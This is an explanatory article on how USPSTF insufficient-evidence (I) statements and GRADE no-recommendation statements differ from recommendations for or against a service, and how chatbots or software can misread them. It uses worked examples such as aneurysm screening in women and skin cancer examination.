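# How AI systems misread "insufficient evidence" and "no recommendation" in clinical guidelines

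## What does an insufficient-evidence statement say?

Panels of experts write clinical guidelines, which give advice on medical care, after reviewing the research. Sometimes a panel finds that the research cannot support advice in either direction. In 2021, for example, the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel that grades screening, counselling and preventive medication, considered whether doctors should test adults for vitamin D deficiency when nothing suggests that they have it. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to assess the balance of benefits and harms. The Task Force calls this conclusion an I statement. The National Academies' *Closing Evidence Gaps in Clinical Prevention* (2022) lists more than forty topics on which the Task Force had issued an I statement for at least one group of people. An I statement is one kind of no-recommendation statement, which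 is any explicit statement by a guideline panel that it recommends neither for nor against an option.

Suppose a healthy 45-year-old asks a chatbot whether to have the vitamin D test. The chatbot could decline to discuss the test because the experts have given no advice. It could answer that the experts have no objection, so the test is a sensible precaution. Or it could say that adults without symptoms should not have the test. Each answer mistakenly converts a statement that makes no recommendation into a refusal, an endorsement or an absolute rule. A developer who turns guidance into if-then instructions for software can make the same mistakes.

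### How the Task Force grades a service

The Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force* (2025) describes the task force as an independent panel of 16 volunteer experts in prevention, primary care and the evaluation of evidence. For each topic, the panel publishes a research plan, reviews the available studies with help from a federal agency, posts a draft for public comment and issues a final version. The process generally takes one to two years. The panel therefore issues an I statement after searching for evidence, as it does with the other grades.

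The grade depends on the panel's judgements of net benefit and of the certainty of the evidence. The USPSTF's *Grade Definitions* define net benefit as the benefit of a service minus its harm when ordinary primary care practices deliver it. Certainty is how confident the panel is that the estimated effects are close to the true ones. The Task Force applies it to net benefit as a whole, defining it as the likelihood that its assessment is correct. If certainty is high, future studies are unlikely to change the conclusion; if it is moderate, they might; and if it is low, the panel cannot estimate the effects on health.

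| Grade | Net benefit | Certainty | Advice to the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Substantial | High | Offer the service |
| B | Moderate, or moderate to substantial | High that it is moderate, or moderate that it is at least that | Offer the service |
| C | Small | Moderate or high | Offer it to selected patients, depending on their circumstances and preferences |
| D | None, or harms exceed benefits | Moderate or high | Discourage the service |
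| I | Unknown | Low | None for or against; a patient who has the service should understand the uncertainty |

A USPSTF I statement means that certainty about a service's net benefit is low, not that the service ranks below a D, as the order of the letters might suggest. The USPSTF procedure manual shows this in a grid whose columns run from substantial net benefit to zero or negative net benefit and whose rows run from high to low certainty. The letters A to D fill the two upper rows, while a single entry, "Insufficient", spans every column of the low-certainty row. A service with an I statement may therefore turn out to do a great deal of good, a little, or none, or to cause harm. For this reason, the manual classes the I statement as "a statement and not a recommendation".

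The grid also separates certainty of evidence from strength of recommendation (how firmly a panel advises for or against an option), which people often confuse. The panel gives a C when it is highly certain that a benefit is small. It can also advise firmly against a service when it is only moderately certain, which gives a D.

### One topic with four different answers

Guidance on screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm shows the grades side by side. This condition is a swelling of the aorta, the body's main artery, to a diameter of 3.0 cm or more in the abdomen. Most aneurysms cause no symptoms until they rupture, and a rupture carries a risk of death as high as 81%. Ultrasound detects at least 94% of them without radiation. There is little dispute about the test's accuracy, so the main question is whether finding aneurysms in people who feel well prevents enough deaths to justify the extra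 surgery that follows.

In the USPSTF's *Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm* (2019), the grade for screening depends on sex, smoking and family history. Screening gets a B for men aged 65 to 75 who have ever smoked (moderate net benefit), a C for men of that age who have never smoked (small net benefit), and a D for women who have never smoked and have no family history of aneurysm. It gets an I statement for women aged 65 to 75 who have ever smoked or have a family history.

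The grades for men rest on four randomised trials with 134,271 participants, most of them men aged 65 or older. The reviewers pooled the trials and found that inviting people to a single scan reduced deaths from aneurysm by 35%, and that doctors needed to screen 305 men to prevent one such death. They found no effect on deaths from all causes, and about 40% more operations among those invited. Smoking is the strongest predictor of an aneurysm, so a man who has never smoked has less to gain from the scan. His doctor should consider his family history, other risks and wishes before offering it.

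Only one of the four trials, in Chichester, England, enrolled women. Its researchers found aneurysms in 1.3% of the women and 7.6% of the men. After five years, 0.06% of the women invited to screening had died of an aneurysm, compared with 0.04% of the women in the control group. At those rates, a group of 5,000 women would have two or three such deaths, which is too few to tell whether screening halves the deaths or has no effect.

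This is the difference between absence of evidence and evidence of absence. If a trial is too small to detect a worthwhile benefit, finding none leaves the question open. Researchers can conclude that there is no such benefit only if the trial would probably have detected one. The Task Force judged the Chichester trial underpowered, meaning too small, and did not take its result as proof that screening fails in women.

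Women who have smoked may also have both more to gain and more to lose. Their risk of an aneurysm is higher than that of other women, and small aneurysms rupture more readily in women than in men. But surgery is also more dangerous for women. Within 30 days of an open repair, 5.37% of women die, compared with 2.82% of men. When surgeons instead pass a graft through a blood vessel, which is less invasive, the figures are 2.31% and 1.37%. No trial has shown whether the benefit outweighs the harm for women who have smoked.

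The panel gave screening a D for women without either risk factor, even though the same small trial is the only one that included them. A plausible explanation is that so few of these women have an aneurysm that a scan can do them little good, while the dangers of surgery remain. The USPSTF manual allows the panel to reason from indirect evidence, and to accept weaker evidence for harms than for benefits, particularly when the patients are well. Choosing between a D and an I is therefore partly a matter of judgement, although the two conclusions mean different things.

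The USPSTF's *Clinical Summary* (2019) gives clinicians an instruction for three of the groups: perform the scan once in men who have smoked, offer it selectively to men who have not, and do not screen women with neither risk factor. For the fourth group, it describes the evidence and gives no instruction to screen or to refrain. A doctor who tells a 70-year-old woman who used to smoke that the panel advises against a scan is giving her the D grade meant for women with neither risk factor, while a doctor who tells her that the panel recommends the scan is giving her the B grade meant for men who have smoked.

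### Five situations that are easy to confuse

"There is no good evidence for it" can describe at least five states of affairs, and the Task Force responds to them differently.

| State of the research | What the Task Force issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No studies exist | I statement | No screening trial reported results for women with a family history of aneurysm |
| Studies are poor, too small or in conflict | I statement | The one aneurysm trial that enrolled women |
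| Good studies show no net benefit, or net harm | D | Beta-carotene or vitamin E to prevent cancer or heart disease (2014) |
| Benefits and harms are closely balanced | C | Aneurysm screening in men who have never smoked |
| Nobody has reviewed the question | Nothing | A new screening test before any systematic review |

An I statement covers both missing studies and inadequate ones, so it does not imply that nobody has done any research. A reader has to check the rationale to learn which the panel found. According to the USPSTF definitions, evidence can be insufficient because the studies are few or small, have serious flaws, contradict one another, leave out important health outcomes or do not carry over to ordinary practice. There can also be a gap in the chain of evidence that links a test to better health. For instance, many studies may show that a test finds a disease early and that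 a treatment helps people who are already ill, but none may show that people live longer or better when doctors look for the disease before it causes symptoms.

The Task Force has issued both D grades and I statements on closely related uses of dietary supplements. In 2014, according to the National Academies, it recommended against beta-carotene and vitamin E for preventing cancer and cardiovascular disease, and in the same document found the evidence on multivitamins insufficient. In 2018 it recommended against low daily doses of vitamin D and calcium (up to 400 IU and 1,000 mg) for preventing fractures in postmenopausal women living at home, but issued an I statement for higher doses in the same women. The summary "the Task Force does not recommend supplements" is literally true of all four cases, but it omits that the panel reached a verdict on only two of them.

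A C grade is harder to distinguish from an I statement, because both usually lead to a conversation with the patient and because the C grade itself meant "no recommendation" before 2007. But with a C, unlike an I statement, the doctor can say how the benefits and harms balance on average. For example, the doctor can tell a man who has never smoked that screening does a little more good than harm on average, and that the right choice depends on his own risks and how he feels about surgery.

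When nobody has reviewed a question, there is no statement to interpret. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) describes the USPSTF's November 2026 meeting, its first to take up recommendations since March 2025. Three invited experts spoke on topics "in the news" and argued for wider screening, but no systematic review accompanied their presentations. Members asked whether such screening improves long-term outcomes in people who are not already at elevated risk, and the presenters acknowledged that the evidence is limited. The panel had not searched for the studies, appraised them or voted, so nobody could yet say whether the evidence was sufficient. The exchange was therefore not an I statement, though it may sound like one.

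Such gaps also occur within topics the panel has reviewed. The aneurysm review covered adults aged 50 and older, but the grades for men apply only to those aged 65 to 75. A 58-year-old man who smokes has neither a recommendation nor an I statement. A chatbot that reports one of the grades as if it applied to him makes a different kind of error, because it extends the panel's conclusion to someone outside the group it covers.

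### Whom an I statement concerns

Screening means looking for a disease in people who have no sign of it. The USPSTF manual limits all of the panel's recommendations to people without signs or symptoms of the condition in question, and to services that primary care practices provide or can refer patients to. The same limits apply to I statements. In 2021 the Task Force found the evidence insufficient on screening older adults for hearing loss. That conclusion applies to a 70-year-old with no known hearing problem, but not to one who can no longer follow a conversation and wants to know why. A hearing test for the second person is part of a diagnosis, and other guidance and the doctor's judgement govern it.

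The I statement on aneurysm screening applies to a woman of 70 who used to smoke and feels well. If she develops sudden, severe pain in her abdomen or back, she needs urgent assessment, and a rupturing aneurysm is one possible cause. The lack of evidence on scanning healthy women is no reason to withhold a scan from her. Someone who reads "insufficient evidence for ultrasound in women who have smoked" without the words "screening" and "asymptomatic" could easily miss this. A rule that stores only the test, the sex and the grade could lead to the same mistake.

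An I statement also applies only to a particular purpose of the service. The 2018 statement on higher doses of vitamin D and calcium covered preventing first fractures in women living at home, not treating osteoporosis or a known deficiency. To apply an I statement correctly, a reader needs to know which service, purpose and population it covers, and that people in that population have no symptoms.

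I statements are also the panel's most frequent result. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026), in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, counted 142 recommendations on 90 topics on the Task Force's website on 13 May 2025, including I statements and counting each population within a topic separately. Of these, 58 (41%) were I statements, slightly more than the A and B grades combined. There were 40 B grades, 22 D, 14 A and 8 C. A system that read every I as a D would report that the panel advises against 80 services instead of 22, and one that read every I as an endorsement would report 112 services to offer routinely instead of 54.

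## What should a clinician do when the evidence is insufficient?

A doctor whose patient asks about a service with an I statement still has to decide whether to provide it. For years the Task Force offered little help with that decision, and doctors complained. *Update on the Methods of the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force* (Petitti, Teutsch and colleagues, 2009), written on the panel's behalf, describes the complaints and what the panel did about them.

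### From "I recommendation" to "I statement"

The USPSTF used to call an I statement a recommendation. Its earlier list of standard wordings had "Recommendation: I" directly after "Recommendation: D", with text to the effect that the evidence was insufficient to recommend for or against providing the service routinely. Clinicians pointed out that this was not a recommendation. Some called it "useless" or "worse than useless", although Petitti and colleagues report those remarks only as anecdotes. In focus groups, primary care clinicians commonly asked what they should do with an individual patient when the net benefit was unknown.

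Clinicians cannot wait for better studies. The strongest evidence comes from several large randomised trials, which are not feasible for most preventive services. A trial of counselling may have to standardise the sessions so strictly that it removes the tailoring to each person that makes counselling work. Preventive care for children may affect health too slowly for a trial to be practical. Other trials would cost too much or attract too few participants. The panel also considers other kinds of study, but often still cannot reach even moderate certainty.

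In spring 2005 the Task Force held a workshop with its research staff to reduce the confusion. One proposal was to "nuance the I" by adding a suggestion for or against the service to each I. A cheap, safe test for a serious disease, for example, might have received an I with a suggestion in favor. Participants brought possible criteria for choosing the suggestion and added more in a brainstorming session.

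The group rejected the proposal. Leaning towards yes would have asked clinicians to offer a service routinely without at least moderate certainty that it does more good than harm across the population. That would have violated one of the panel's guiding principles, avoiding overall harm. The principle matters especially in prevention because the patients feel well. According to the USPSTF's *Procedure Manual Section 6. Methods for Arriving at a Recommendation*, most people who receive a preventive service do not benefit from it, and those who do may wait years, while the harms are often immediate.

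This reason rules out leaning towards yes, but not leaning towards no, because leaning towards no would not expose anyone to an unproven service. Petitti and colleagues give no separate argument against leaning towards no, but a panel that discouraged a service without knowing its net benefit would in effect be giving it a D grade without the evidence that grade requires.

The workshop led the Task Force to rename the "I recommendation" an "I statement". The standard wording now describes what the panel knows instead of what it is prepared to recommend. The Task Force also decided against adopting GRADE, a widely used rating method that, according to Petitti and colleagues, produces a recommendation for or against on every topic. They suggest that treatment and prevention call for different approaches. A sick patient needs a decision about treatment, but they consider it "perfectly acceptable"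 not to offer a healthy person a test with no evidence of net benefit. A doctor may therefore choose not to offer a service with an I statement, but the statement is not a recommendation against the service.

### Four kinds of information

After the workshop, a follow-up group considered whether clinicians could themselves use the Task Force's criteria for leaning towards or against a service. It found that almost all the criteria fell into four categories: preventable burden, potential harm, cost and current practice. In 2006 the Task Force agreed that the research centres that review its evidence should collect information on all four.

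**Preventable burden** is the death, disability and suffering that the condition causes. When the evidence is insufficient, a doctor might look more favourably on a service meant to prevent dementia than on one meant to prevent a rash. The USPSTF manual also notes that a service's benefit cannot exceed the total suffering from the condition.

**Potential harm** includes harm from the service itself and from what follows it, ranging from anxiety after a positive test to death during a follow-up procedure. An unproven operation needs more caution than unproven advice to watch less television. Judging harm is partly subjective. Petitti and colleagues ask, for example, how bad a "mild" stroke is.

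**Cost** covers money and time, including what else the doctor and patient could have done with that time. A skin examination takes a primary care clinician an estimated 10 minutes or more, so examining 1,500 patients once a year would take at least 250 hours. Some of those hours might otherwise go to helping patients stop smoking, which has proven value, or to a problem that the patient came in with.

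**Current practice** is how widely doctors already provide the service. If most do, patients expect it, and a doctor who leaves it out may lose their trust or be sued. Habits are also hard to change, so Petitti and colleagues would focus on changing those for which the evidence is compelling.

Current practice is the most debatable of the four, because a service can be common without doing any good. Doctors who give current practice much weight will tend to keep popular unproven services and pass over equally unproven ones that are less popular. Petitti and colleagues include it because departing from it has consequences for doctors and patients, not because it is evidence of benefit. All four kinds of information describe what is at stake in providing or withholding a service, not whether the service works.

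### The same rating can support different decisions

Petitti and colleagues apply the scheme to visual skin examinations for cancer, which received an I statement in 2009, and to blood pressure checks in adolescents, for which the panel found the evidence insufficient in 2003. The table shows the information they give for each.

| | Skin examination | Blood pressure check in adolescents |
|---|---|---|
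| Preventable burden | About 11,000 deaths a year in the United States, some 8,000 of them from melanoma, the most dangerous common form | A risk factor for high blood pressure in adulthood, which in turn raises the risk of heart disease and stroke |
| Potential harm | Anxiety, and painful biopsies of spots that turn out to be harmless | Labelling a young person as ill; side effects of drugs, whose long-term harms are unknown when treatment starts young |
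| Cost | At least 10 minutes of a clinician's time | A few minutes of a nurse's or assistant's time |
| Current practice | Not widespread | Common |

A doctor could reasonably decide not to examine every patient's skin, because the burden of skin cancer is low compared with that of some other conditions, the examination takes time, and few doctors do it routinely. The same doctor might recommend an examination to a patient who has spent decades working outdoors, or might examine patients routinely in a sunny state such as Arizona or Florida. Heavy exposure to ultraviolet light raises the risk of skin cancer, so these patients have more to gain if early detection works. Both decisions are consistent with the Task Force's I statement, which still applies to these patients because their higher risk is not evidence that early detection works.

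The panel lacked evidence on the long-term results of treating high blood pressure starting in adolescence, and it was concerned about the harms of taking drugs for so long. Even so, a doctor might decide to check adolescents' blood pressure routinely. The check adds little work when staff are already measuring height and weight, and a high reading might prompt a change in diet or exercise.

The blood pressure check may do as much harm as the skin examination, since it could lead to decades of drug treatment. But the doctor can respond to a raised reading with advice on diet instead of drugs, so the case for checking depends partly on what the doctor intends to do with the result. Another doctor, more worried about telling healthy teenagers that they have a medical problem, might decide against checking. Software that turned every I statement into "offer" or "do not offer" would remove this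 choice.

A doctor should also consider whether a proven alternative exists. In 2008 the Task Force found insufficient evidence for CT colonography, a scan of the bowel for signs of cancer, although other methods of screening for the disease were already established. The scan is costly, exposes the patient to radiation and can turn up unrelated findings that lead to further tests. But patients who object to the established methods may go without screening altogether. Petitti and colleagues suggest that a doctor might still discuss CT colonography with these patients if a good scan is available locally.

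### Who weighs the information?

The Task Force does not summarise each of the four kinds of information as favourable or unfavourable, and it gives no weights or formula for combining them into an overall judgement, nor does it make that judgement itself. If a condition is serious and the test is common, but the follow-up is dangerous and takes up much of the doctor's time, the doctor has to decide which considerations matter more.

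One objection is that this leaves the hardest part, deciding what to do, to the clinician. Clinicians had asked for a course of action, and the Task Force gave them more information to consider. The panel has expert members, research staff and a year or more for each topic, whereas a doctor may have a few minutes. Two careful doctors could also read the same information and treat similar patients differently.

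Petitti and colleagues reply that clinicians probably weigh these factors already, and that the panel can help by supplying facts that clinicians could not quickly find. Another reason to leave the weighing to clinicians is that the importance of each factor depends on the patient and the place, as the Arizona example shows. An overall judgement from the panel would also bring back the lean that it rejected in 2005.

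The reply is persuasive for factors that vary, such as a patient's exposure to the sun or fear of surgery, but weaker for those that are much the same everywhere, such as the pain of a biopsy. The panel can judge how much that pain should count at least as well as a busy doctor can. Petitti and colleagues hoped that the information would lead to more explicit thinking and better discussions with patients, but they did not report testing whether it did.

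### How the Task Force uses the scheme now

The current procedure manual keeps parts of the scheme, but its account of the I statement does not present the four kinds of information as a set. Instead, the USPSTF tells clinicians to read the clinical considerations section, which accompanies I statements as well as graded recommendations. In its *Procedure Manual Appendix V. Work Plan/Research Plan Template*, the USPSTF does list "Potential Preventable Burden" and "Current Practice" as possible headings for evidence gaps, and it asks reviewers what percentage of eligible patients have had the service. Under the USPSTF guidance on planning a review, reviewers may gather this background through targeted searches, surveys or expert advice, and need not search for it systematically. A doctor should therefore not assume that the panel has examined current practice as thoroughly as benefits and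 harms.

The treatment of cost has changed the most. The manual allows the panel to count time and effort as harms when a service requires substantially more of them than other preventive services. The panel does not consider financial costs when weighing benefits against harms, but it may report them as background.

The USPSTF's *Skin Cancer* (2023) again found the evidence on visual examination insufficient. Its section "Suggestions for Practice Regarding the I Statement" covers preventable burden, potential harms and current practice, but it has no heading for cost and omits the 10-minute estimate that counted against routine examination in 2009. The panel notes that recent data on current practice are limited and cites a survey in which 81.3% of dermatologists, 59.6% of family practice clinicians and 56.4% of internists reported doing skin cancer screening examinations.

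The panel still recommends neither for nor against screening people without symptoms. It said so when members of the public asked about people at higher risk, and it encouraged clinicians to use their judgement. The panel also still uses some of the old language. On the same page, the I statement appears under the question "What does the USPSTF recommend?", and the panel calls it "this recommendation".

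In at least one case, the Task Force has combined an I statement with firm advice about alternatives. It found insufficient evidence on e-cigarettes as a way to stop smoking, and in the same entry, which the National Academies reproduce, it recommended that clinicians direct people who use tobacco to other methods with proven effectiveness and established safety. A doctor who follows this advice will usually suggest something other than e-cigarettes, but the advice is based on evidence that the other methods work. The panel has not concluded that e-cigarettes fail or do more harm than good.

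### Explaining the uncertainty to the patient

The Task Force's general instruction for I statements is that if a clinician offers the service, the patient should understand the uncertainty about its benefits and harms. This neither requires clinicians to raise every unproven service with every patient nor forbids them from offering one. *These USPSTF recommendations should be on your radar* (*The Journal of Family Practice*, 2023) adds that the physician should understand the uncertainty too, and that other organisations often recommend services for which the Task Force finds the evidence insufficient. A patient may therefore arrive believing that a service is proven. The Task Force found no professional organisation in the United States that recommends skin examinations for screening, but the American Academy of Dermatology encourages its members to hold free screening events.

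Telling a patient that experts do not know is not enough to explain the uncertainty. For example, six studies of routine skin cancer examinations, with almost three million participants, gave inconsistent results or found that the examinations detected no more skin cancers or precancerous spots than usual care or an examination of a particular spot. A patient who knew only the survival rates could infer that routine examinations save lives, because five-year survival is about 99.5% for melanoma still confined to its original site and 31.9% for melanoma that has spread to distant parts of the body.

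The evidence on deaths is also unsettled. A one-year screening programme in one region of Germany examined 360,288 people, and melanoma deaths there then fell by 49% over five years compared with surrounding areas. By ten years the death rate had returned to about its starting level. Germany later introduced screening nationwide, and the rate rose from 2.7 to 3.4 deaths per 100,000 people. None of these figures came from randomised trials, so researchers cannot tell how many people would have died without screening.

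A doctor who offers a skin examination could explain that it may find a melanoma early, but that studies have not settled whether routine examinations reduce deaths from the disease. The patient should also know that the examination detects only 40% to 70% of melanomas and can lead to scars, worry and treatment for a cancer that would never have caused trouble. The doctor can then discuss the patient's sun exposure and feelings about a biopsy. The I statement does not apply to a patient who has already noticed a changing mole and needs a diagnostic examination.

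## Why do some guideline panels decline to recommend?

Just over half of the organisations that write clinical guidelines use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), according to Nagavci, Andrews and colleagues (2026) in *The Semmelweis Framework*. GRADE's developers urge panels to make a recommendation even when the evidence is weak, whereas the Task Force issues an I statement. One panel can therefore publish a cautious recommendation while another, reading the same poor studies, publishes none.

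### How GRADE turns evidence into a recommendation

A panel using GRADE compares two options, such as a drug and no treatment, and lists the outcomes that matter to patients. For each outcome, it estimates the effect and rates its confidence in that estimate. It then rates its overall confidence based on the outcomes it considers critical. The panel recommends an option if the desirable consequences outweigh the undesirable ones, and recommends against it if the reverse is true. The strength of the recommendation depends on how sure the panel is of that balance.

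To weigh different outcomes, a panel has to decide how much each one matters. *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of patients at risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Anticoagulant drugs prevent strokes but cause bleeding. Most of the patients would accept a 22% risk of serious bleeding to reduce their chance of a stroke by 8%, though a few would accept only a small risk. An American panel assumed that preventing one stroke was worth three serious bleeds. On that assumption, a drug that prevented 10 strokes in every 1,000 patients would be worth taking if it caused 20 serious bleeds, but not if it caused 40.

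The panel also considers how sure it is of patients' values, how much those values vary and, often, what the option costs. The Task Force leaves much of this to the clinician. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), which sets out the current version of the method, treats costs, feasibility and equity as secondary considerations that matter most when a panel advises on policy for a whole population.

Panels make a strong recommendation when they believe all or almost all informed people would choose the option. Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, give the example of folate supplements before and during pregnancy. The supplements are cheap, have no proven adverse effects and prevent serious defects of the baby's brain and spine. A conditional recommendation, also called a weak one, means that most informed people would choose the option but a substantial number would not.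 For example, most women with early breast cancer would choose chemotherapy after surgery, but some would decide the small gain in survival does not justify the side effects.

The word "weak" leads readers to confuse a weak recommendation with weak evidence or assume they can ignore it. A weak, or conditional, recommendation calls for a longer conversation with the patient. Andrews and colleagues advise against using one to judge a doctor's care, except to check whether the doctor informed patients and helped them decide.

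### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

Under GRADE, low-certainty evidence usually leads to a conditional recommendation, but in special circumstances it can support a strong one. Andrews and colleagues identify five such circumstances. In each, the panel would have little to regret if later studies proved it wrong.

| What the panel knows | Example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence suggests a benefit when life is in danger | A brain haemorrhage in a patient taking the anticoagulant warfarin | Give plasma or vitamin K to limit the bleeding |
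| The benefit is uncertain, but the harm or high cost is well established | Whole-body scans to look for cancer | Do not scan |
| Weak evidence suggests that two options work equally well, and good evidence shows that one is less harmful | An early stomach lymphoma linked to the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* | Treat the infection before considering radiation or surgery |
| Good evidence shows that two options work equally well, and weak evidence suggests that one is more harmful | Drugs for high blood pressure in pregnancy | Use labetalol or nifedipine, and avoid ACE inhibitors |
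| Good evidence shows a modest benefit, and weak evidence suggests a catastrophic harm | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Do not give it |

A GRADE panel may strongly recommend against the whole-body scan without knowing whether it saves lives, because false alarms, invasive follow-up tests and costs are certain. The Task Force, by contrast, would need at least moderate certainty about the scan's net benefit to recommend against it with a D grade.

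Two surveys found that strong recommendations on weak evidence were common, although they are supposed to be rare. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* counted 289 strong recommendations in the organisation's GRADE guidelines, of which 160 (55%) rested on low or very low confidence in the estimated effects. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations (64%) in a set of national guidelines rested on low or very low certainty evidence or on no studies. These totals do not show how many of the recommendations were unjustified. In five of the national guidelines, every strong recommendation had this weak support, but three of the five dealt with emergencies, where GRADE most readily allows it.

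Hormone replacement therapy shows what can go wrong when panels recommend a treatment on weak evidence. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that it substantially reduced the risk of heart disease in postmenopausal women. Equally weak evidence suggested that it increased the risk of breast cancer. Doctors took the panels' recommendations to be strong, and many urged their patients to take hormones. Randomised trials later refuted the benefit for the heart, at least in women well past the menopause, and confirmed the increase in breast cancer. Andrews and colleagues think that the evidence at the time justified only a weak recommendation, perhaps even one against the treatment.

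### Accepted reasons for making no recommendation

In 2009, GRADE had no equivalent of the I statement. Its later guidance, however, allows panels to make no recommendation for any of three reasons, in what Andrews and colleagues call "unusual circumstances".

A panel may have so little confidence in the estimated effects that any recommendation would be speculation. Andrews and colleagues cite the Task Force's I statement on skin examinations as an example. Or the panel may have good evidence but be unable to decide whether to recommend for or against an intervention, because the benefits and harms are so closely balanced and patients' values or the costs are so variable or poorly understood.

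Finally, a panel may decline to recommend when two options carry very different risks and patients will react to them very differently. Adults with thalassaemia major, an inherited blood disorder, may have to choose between a stem cell transplant and continued transfusions. The transplant might cure them, but about a third die early. With transfusions, patients remain ill and their outlook is uncertain. A panel could reasonably conclude that there is no typical patient to advise and that the only sensible recommendation is for doctor and patient to discuss the choice. It should not decline merely because patients will choose differently, since that is true of every conditional recommendation.

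Of the reasons for making no recommendation, only very low confidence in the effects corresponds closely to an I statement. A chatbot that attributed every no-recommendation statement to missing evidence would mislead a patient with thalassaemia, who could learn a good deal from the evidence about the risk of dying after a transplant. The GRADE handbook instructs panels to specify their reason for making no recommendation, and ILCOR's *GRADE Guidelines on No Recommendation* reproduces the handbook for panels working on resuscitation.

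### Recommending a treatment only in research

Panels sometimes face a promising treatment with considerable harms or costs and too little evidence of benefit. If they recommend against it, they may discourage the studies that could settle the question. If they recommend it too soon, doctors may adopt something useless or dangerous, and patients may no longer want to join a trial in which they might not receive it.

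Doctors once gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. The harms to their children included cancers, abnormal reproductive organs and infertility. An early recommendation can also lead a hospital to spend money it cannot get back. Andrews and colleagues give the example of continuous electronic monitoring of the baby's heart, which requires equipment and was recommended in the past for low-risk labour.

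GRADE therefore allows a panel to recommend a treatment only in research, if it meets three conditions:

- the evidence is too weak to support recommending the treatment;
- further studies have a large potential to reduce the uncertainty;
- those studies would be worth their cost.

The panel should say which questions researchers need to answer and which outcomes they should measure. It may add a strong recommendation against using the treatment outside research. Under that recommendation, a patient who cannot join a study should go without the treatment for now, whereas an I statement includes no such instruction.

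### Should panels always recommend something?

Andrews and colleagues encourage panels to "deal with their discomfort" and make a weak recommendation when the evidence is weak, with qualifications if necessary. They argue that doctors and patients have to decide with or without a panel's help, and that doctors rarely have time to study the evidence or consider patients' values as thoroughly as a panel can. They also quote the Task Force's own remark that decision makers cannot wait for the evidence to be certain.

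For some conditions, better evidence may never become available. In *RE: Guideline groups should make recommendations even if the evidence is considered insufficient*, a pair of letters to the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, one correspondent points out that nobody will run randomised trials for many rare diseases. Without expert advice, patients with the same disease may receive different care depending on whom they see. The correspondent thinks expert consensus is especially useful for low-risk, non-invasive measures, such as heart tests for people with certain inherited conditions, as long as the panel labels the evidence as weak.

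The other correspondent would prefer panels to admit that nobody knows what to do, because recommendations based on expert opinion could make care more uniform without improving it, and could make better evidence harder to obtain. Once an operation becomes standard care, researchers may struggle to persuade an ethics board to allow a control group without it. This is a prediction, and the letter gives no example of it happening. A panel could avoid the problem by recommending that the operation be used only in research, but it would have to do so before the operation became standard.

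Bretthauer and Kalager, researchers at the University of Oslo, also want panels to have the courage to make no recommendation. Frontier Science's *When No Guideline Recommendation Is The Best Recommendation In Clinical Practice* summarises their comment in *The Lancet*. They propose that when evidence is lacking, guidelines describe the available choices without recommending one and mark the question as a research priority.

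The Task Force argues in its defence that clinicians offer prevention to healthy people, who can reasonably go without an unproven service. Petitti, Teutsch and colleagues suggest this as a hypothesis about why the two methods differ, but they do not fully compare them.

This defence works well for a doctor deciding whether to bring up a test. It helps less when a healthy patient asks for the test, because the doctor then has to agree or refuse. Supporters of GRADE could also ask why, if it is acceptable not to offer the test, the Task Force does not conditionally recommend against it. The Task Force could reasonably answer that this would amount to a D grade without the evidence for one.

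A recommendation in favour also has financial consequences in the United States, where private insurers have generally had to cover services with an A or B grade at no charge to the patient since 2010 (Ebell and Lin, 2025, *Evidence Considerations for Recent USPSTF Recommendations*). If the Task Force gave those grades on weak evidence, insurers would have to pay for services that may not work. The coverage rule cannot explain the panel's 2005 decision not to recommend for or against services when evidence is insufficient, but it strengthens the case for caution now.

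*Developing clinical practice guidelines* reports broad agreement that every panel should have the option of making no recommendation. Even many people who oppose routinely making recommendations on weak evidence would accept them in an emergency. The dispute is mainly about what a panel should normally do when the evidence is weak, and that depends on how readers treat its advice. A conditional recommendation is useful if doctors notice the word "conditional", but if they overlook it, as they may have done with hormone replacement therapy, a recommendation based on weak evidence can become standard practice.

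Nagavci and colleagues propose better labels as a way to give advice without hiding how little supports it. They report that 42% of organisations using GRADE still rely on expert opinion when evidence is scarce, although GRADE does not formally recognise it as a separate basis for a recommendation. Readers may then be unable to tell how much of the advice came from studies. Under the proposed framework, a panel would put each recommendation in one of four classes:

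| Class | Main support for the recommendation |
|---|---|
| I | Studies that directly compare the options in question |
| II | Comparative studies that differ in an important way, such as in the patients or setting |
| III | Studies of groups of patients with no comparison group |
| IV | Expert judgement, individual cases or reasoning about how the body works |

The framework's developers refined it by applying successive versions to 30 published recommendations. They did not calculate how often reviewers agreed on a recommendation's class, because the scheme kept changing, so its reliability is still unknown. The labels might help a reader, or software, distinguish advice based on trials from advice based on experience, but they would not show whether a panel with only experience to go on should give advice.

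### What kind of research is missing?

A panel that makes no recommendation can still explain what it would need to make one. The National Academies propose sorting gaps in the evidence into three kinds, because different gaps call for different studies.

**Foundational gaps** are gaps in basic knowledge of the condition. Researchers may disagree about how to define or diagnose it, or may not know how and when it damages health. For instance, the Task Force's statement on child maltreatment gives priority to research on how clinicians can identify children at increased risk. Until clinicians have such methods, a large screening trial would have little to test.

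**Analytic framework gaps** are missing links in the chain of evidence between a service and better health. A randomised trial is sometimes the only way to fill such a gap. Between 2018 and 2022, when the National Academies' report was published, the Task Force specifically called for a randomised trial in four I statements.

**Dissemination and implementation gaps** concern how to bring a service into ordinary practice. A service may work in a study but need equipment, staff or follow-up care that many clinics lack. The committee behind the report did not intend these gaps to affect the Task Force's grades, but it wanted researchers to look at them early. Researchers might find, for instance, that the evidence is insufficient for a complicated programme but sufficient for a simpler one.

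The committee also asked the Task Force to mark its most important evidence gaps, and asked federal research staff to outline studies that could fill them. Each outline would name the population, service, comparison and outcomes, and state whether a randomised trial is necessary. It would replace "more research is needed" with a description of the result that could change the panel's mind. The Task Force has also used at least one I statement to identify research that is not needed, which can save funders from paying for another inconclusive study.

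### When guideline bodies disagree

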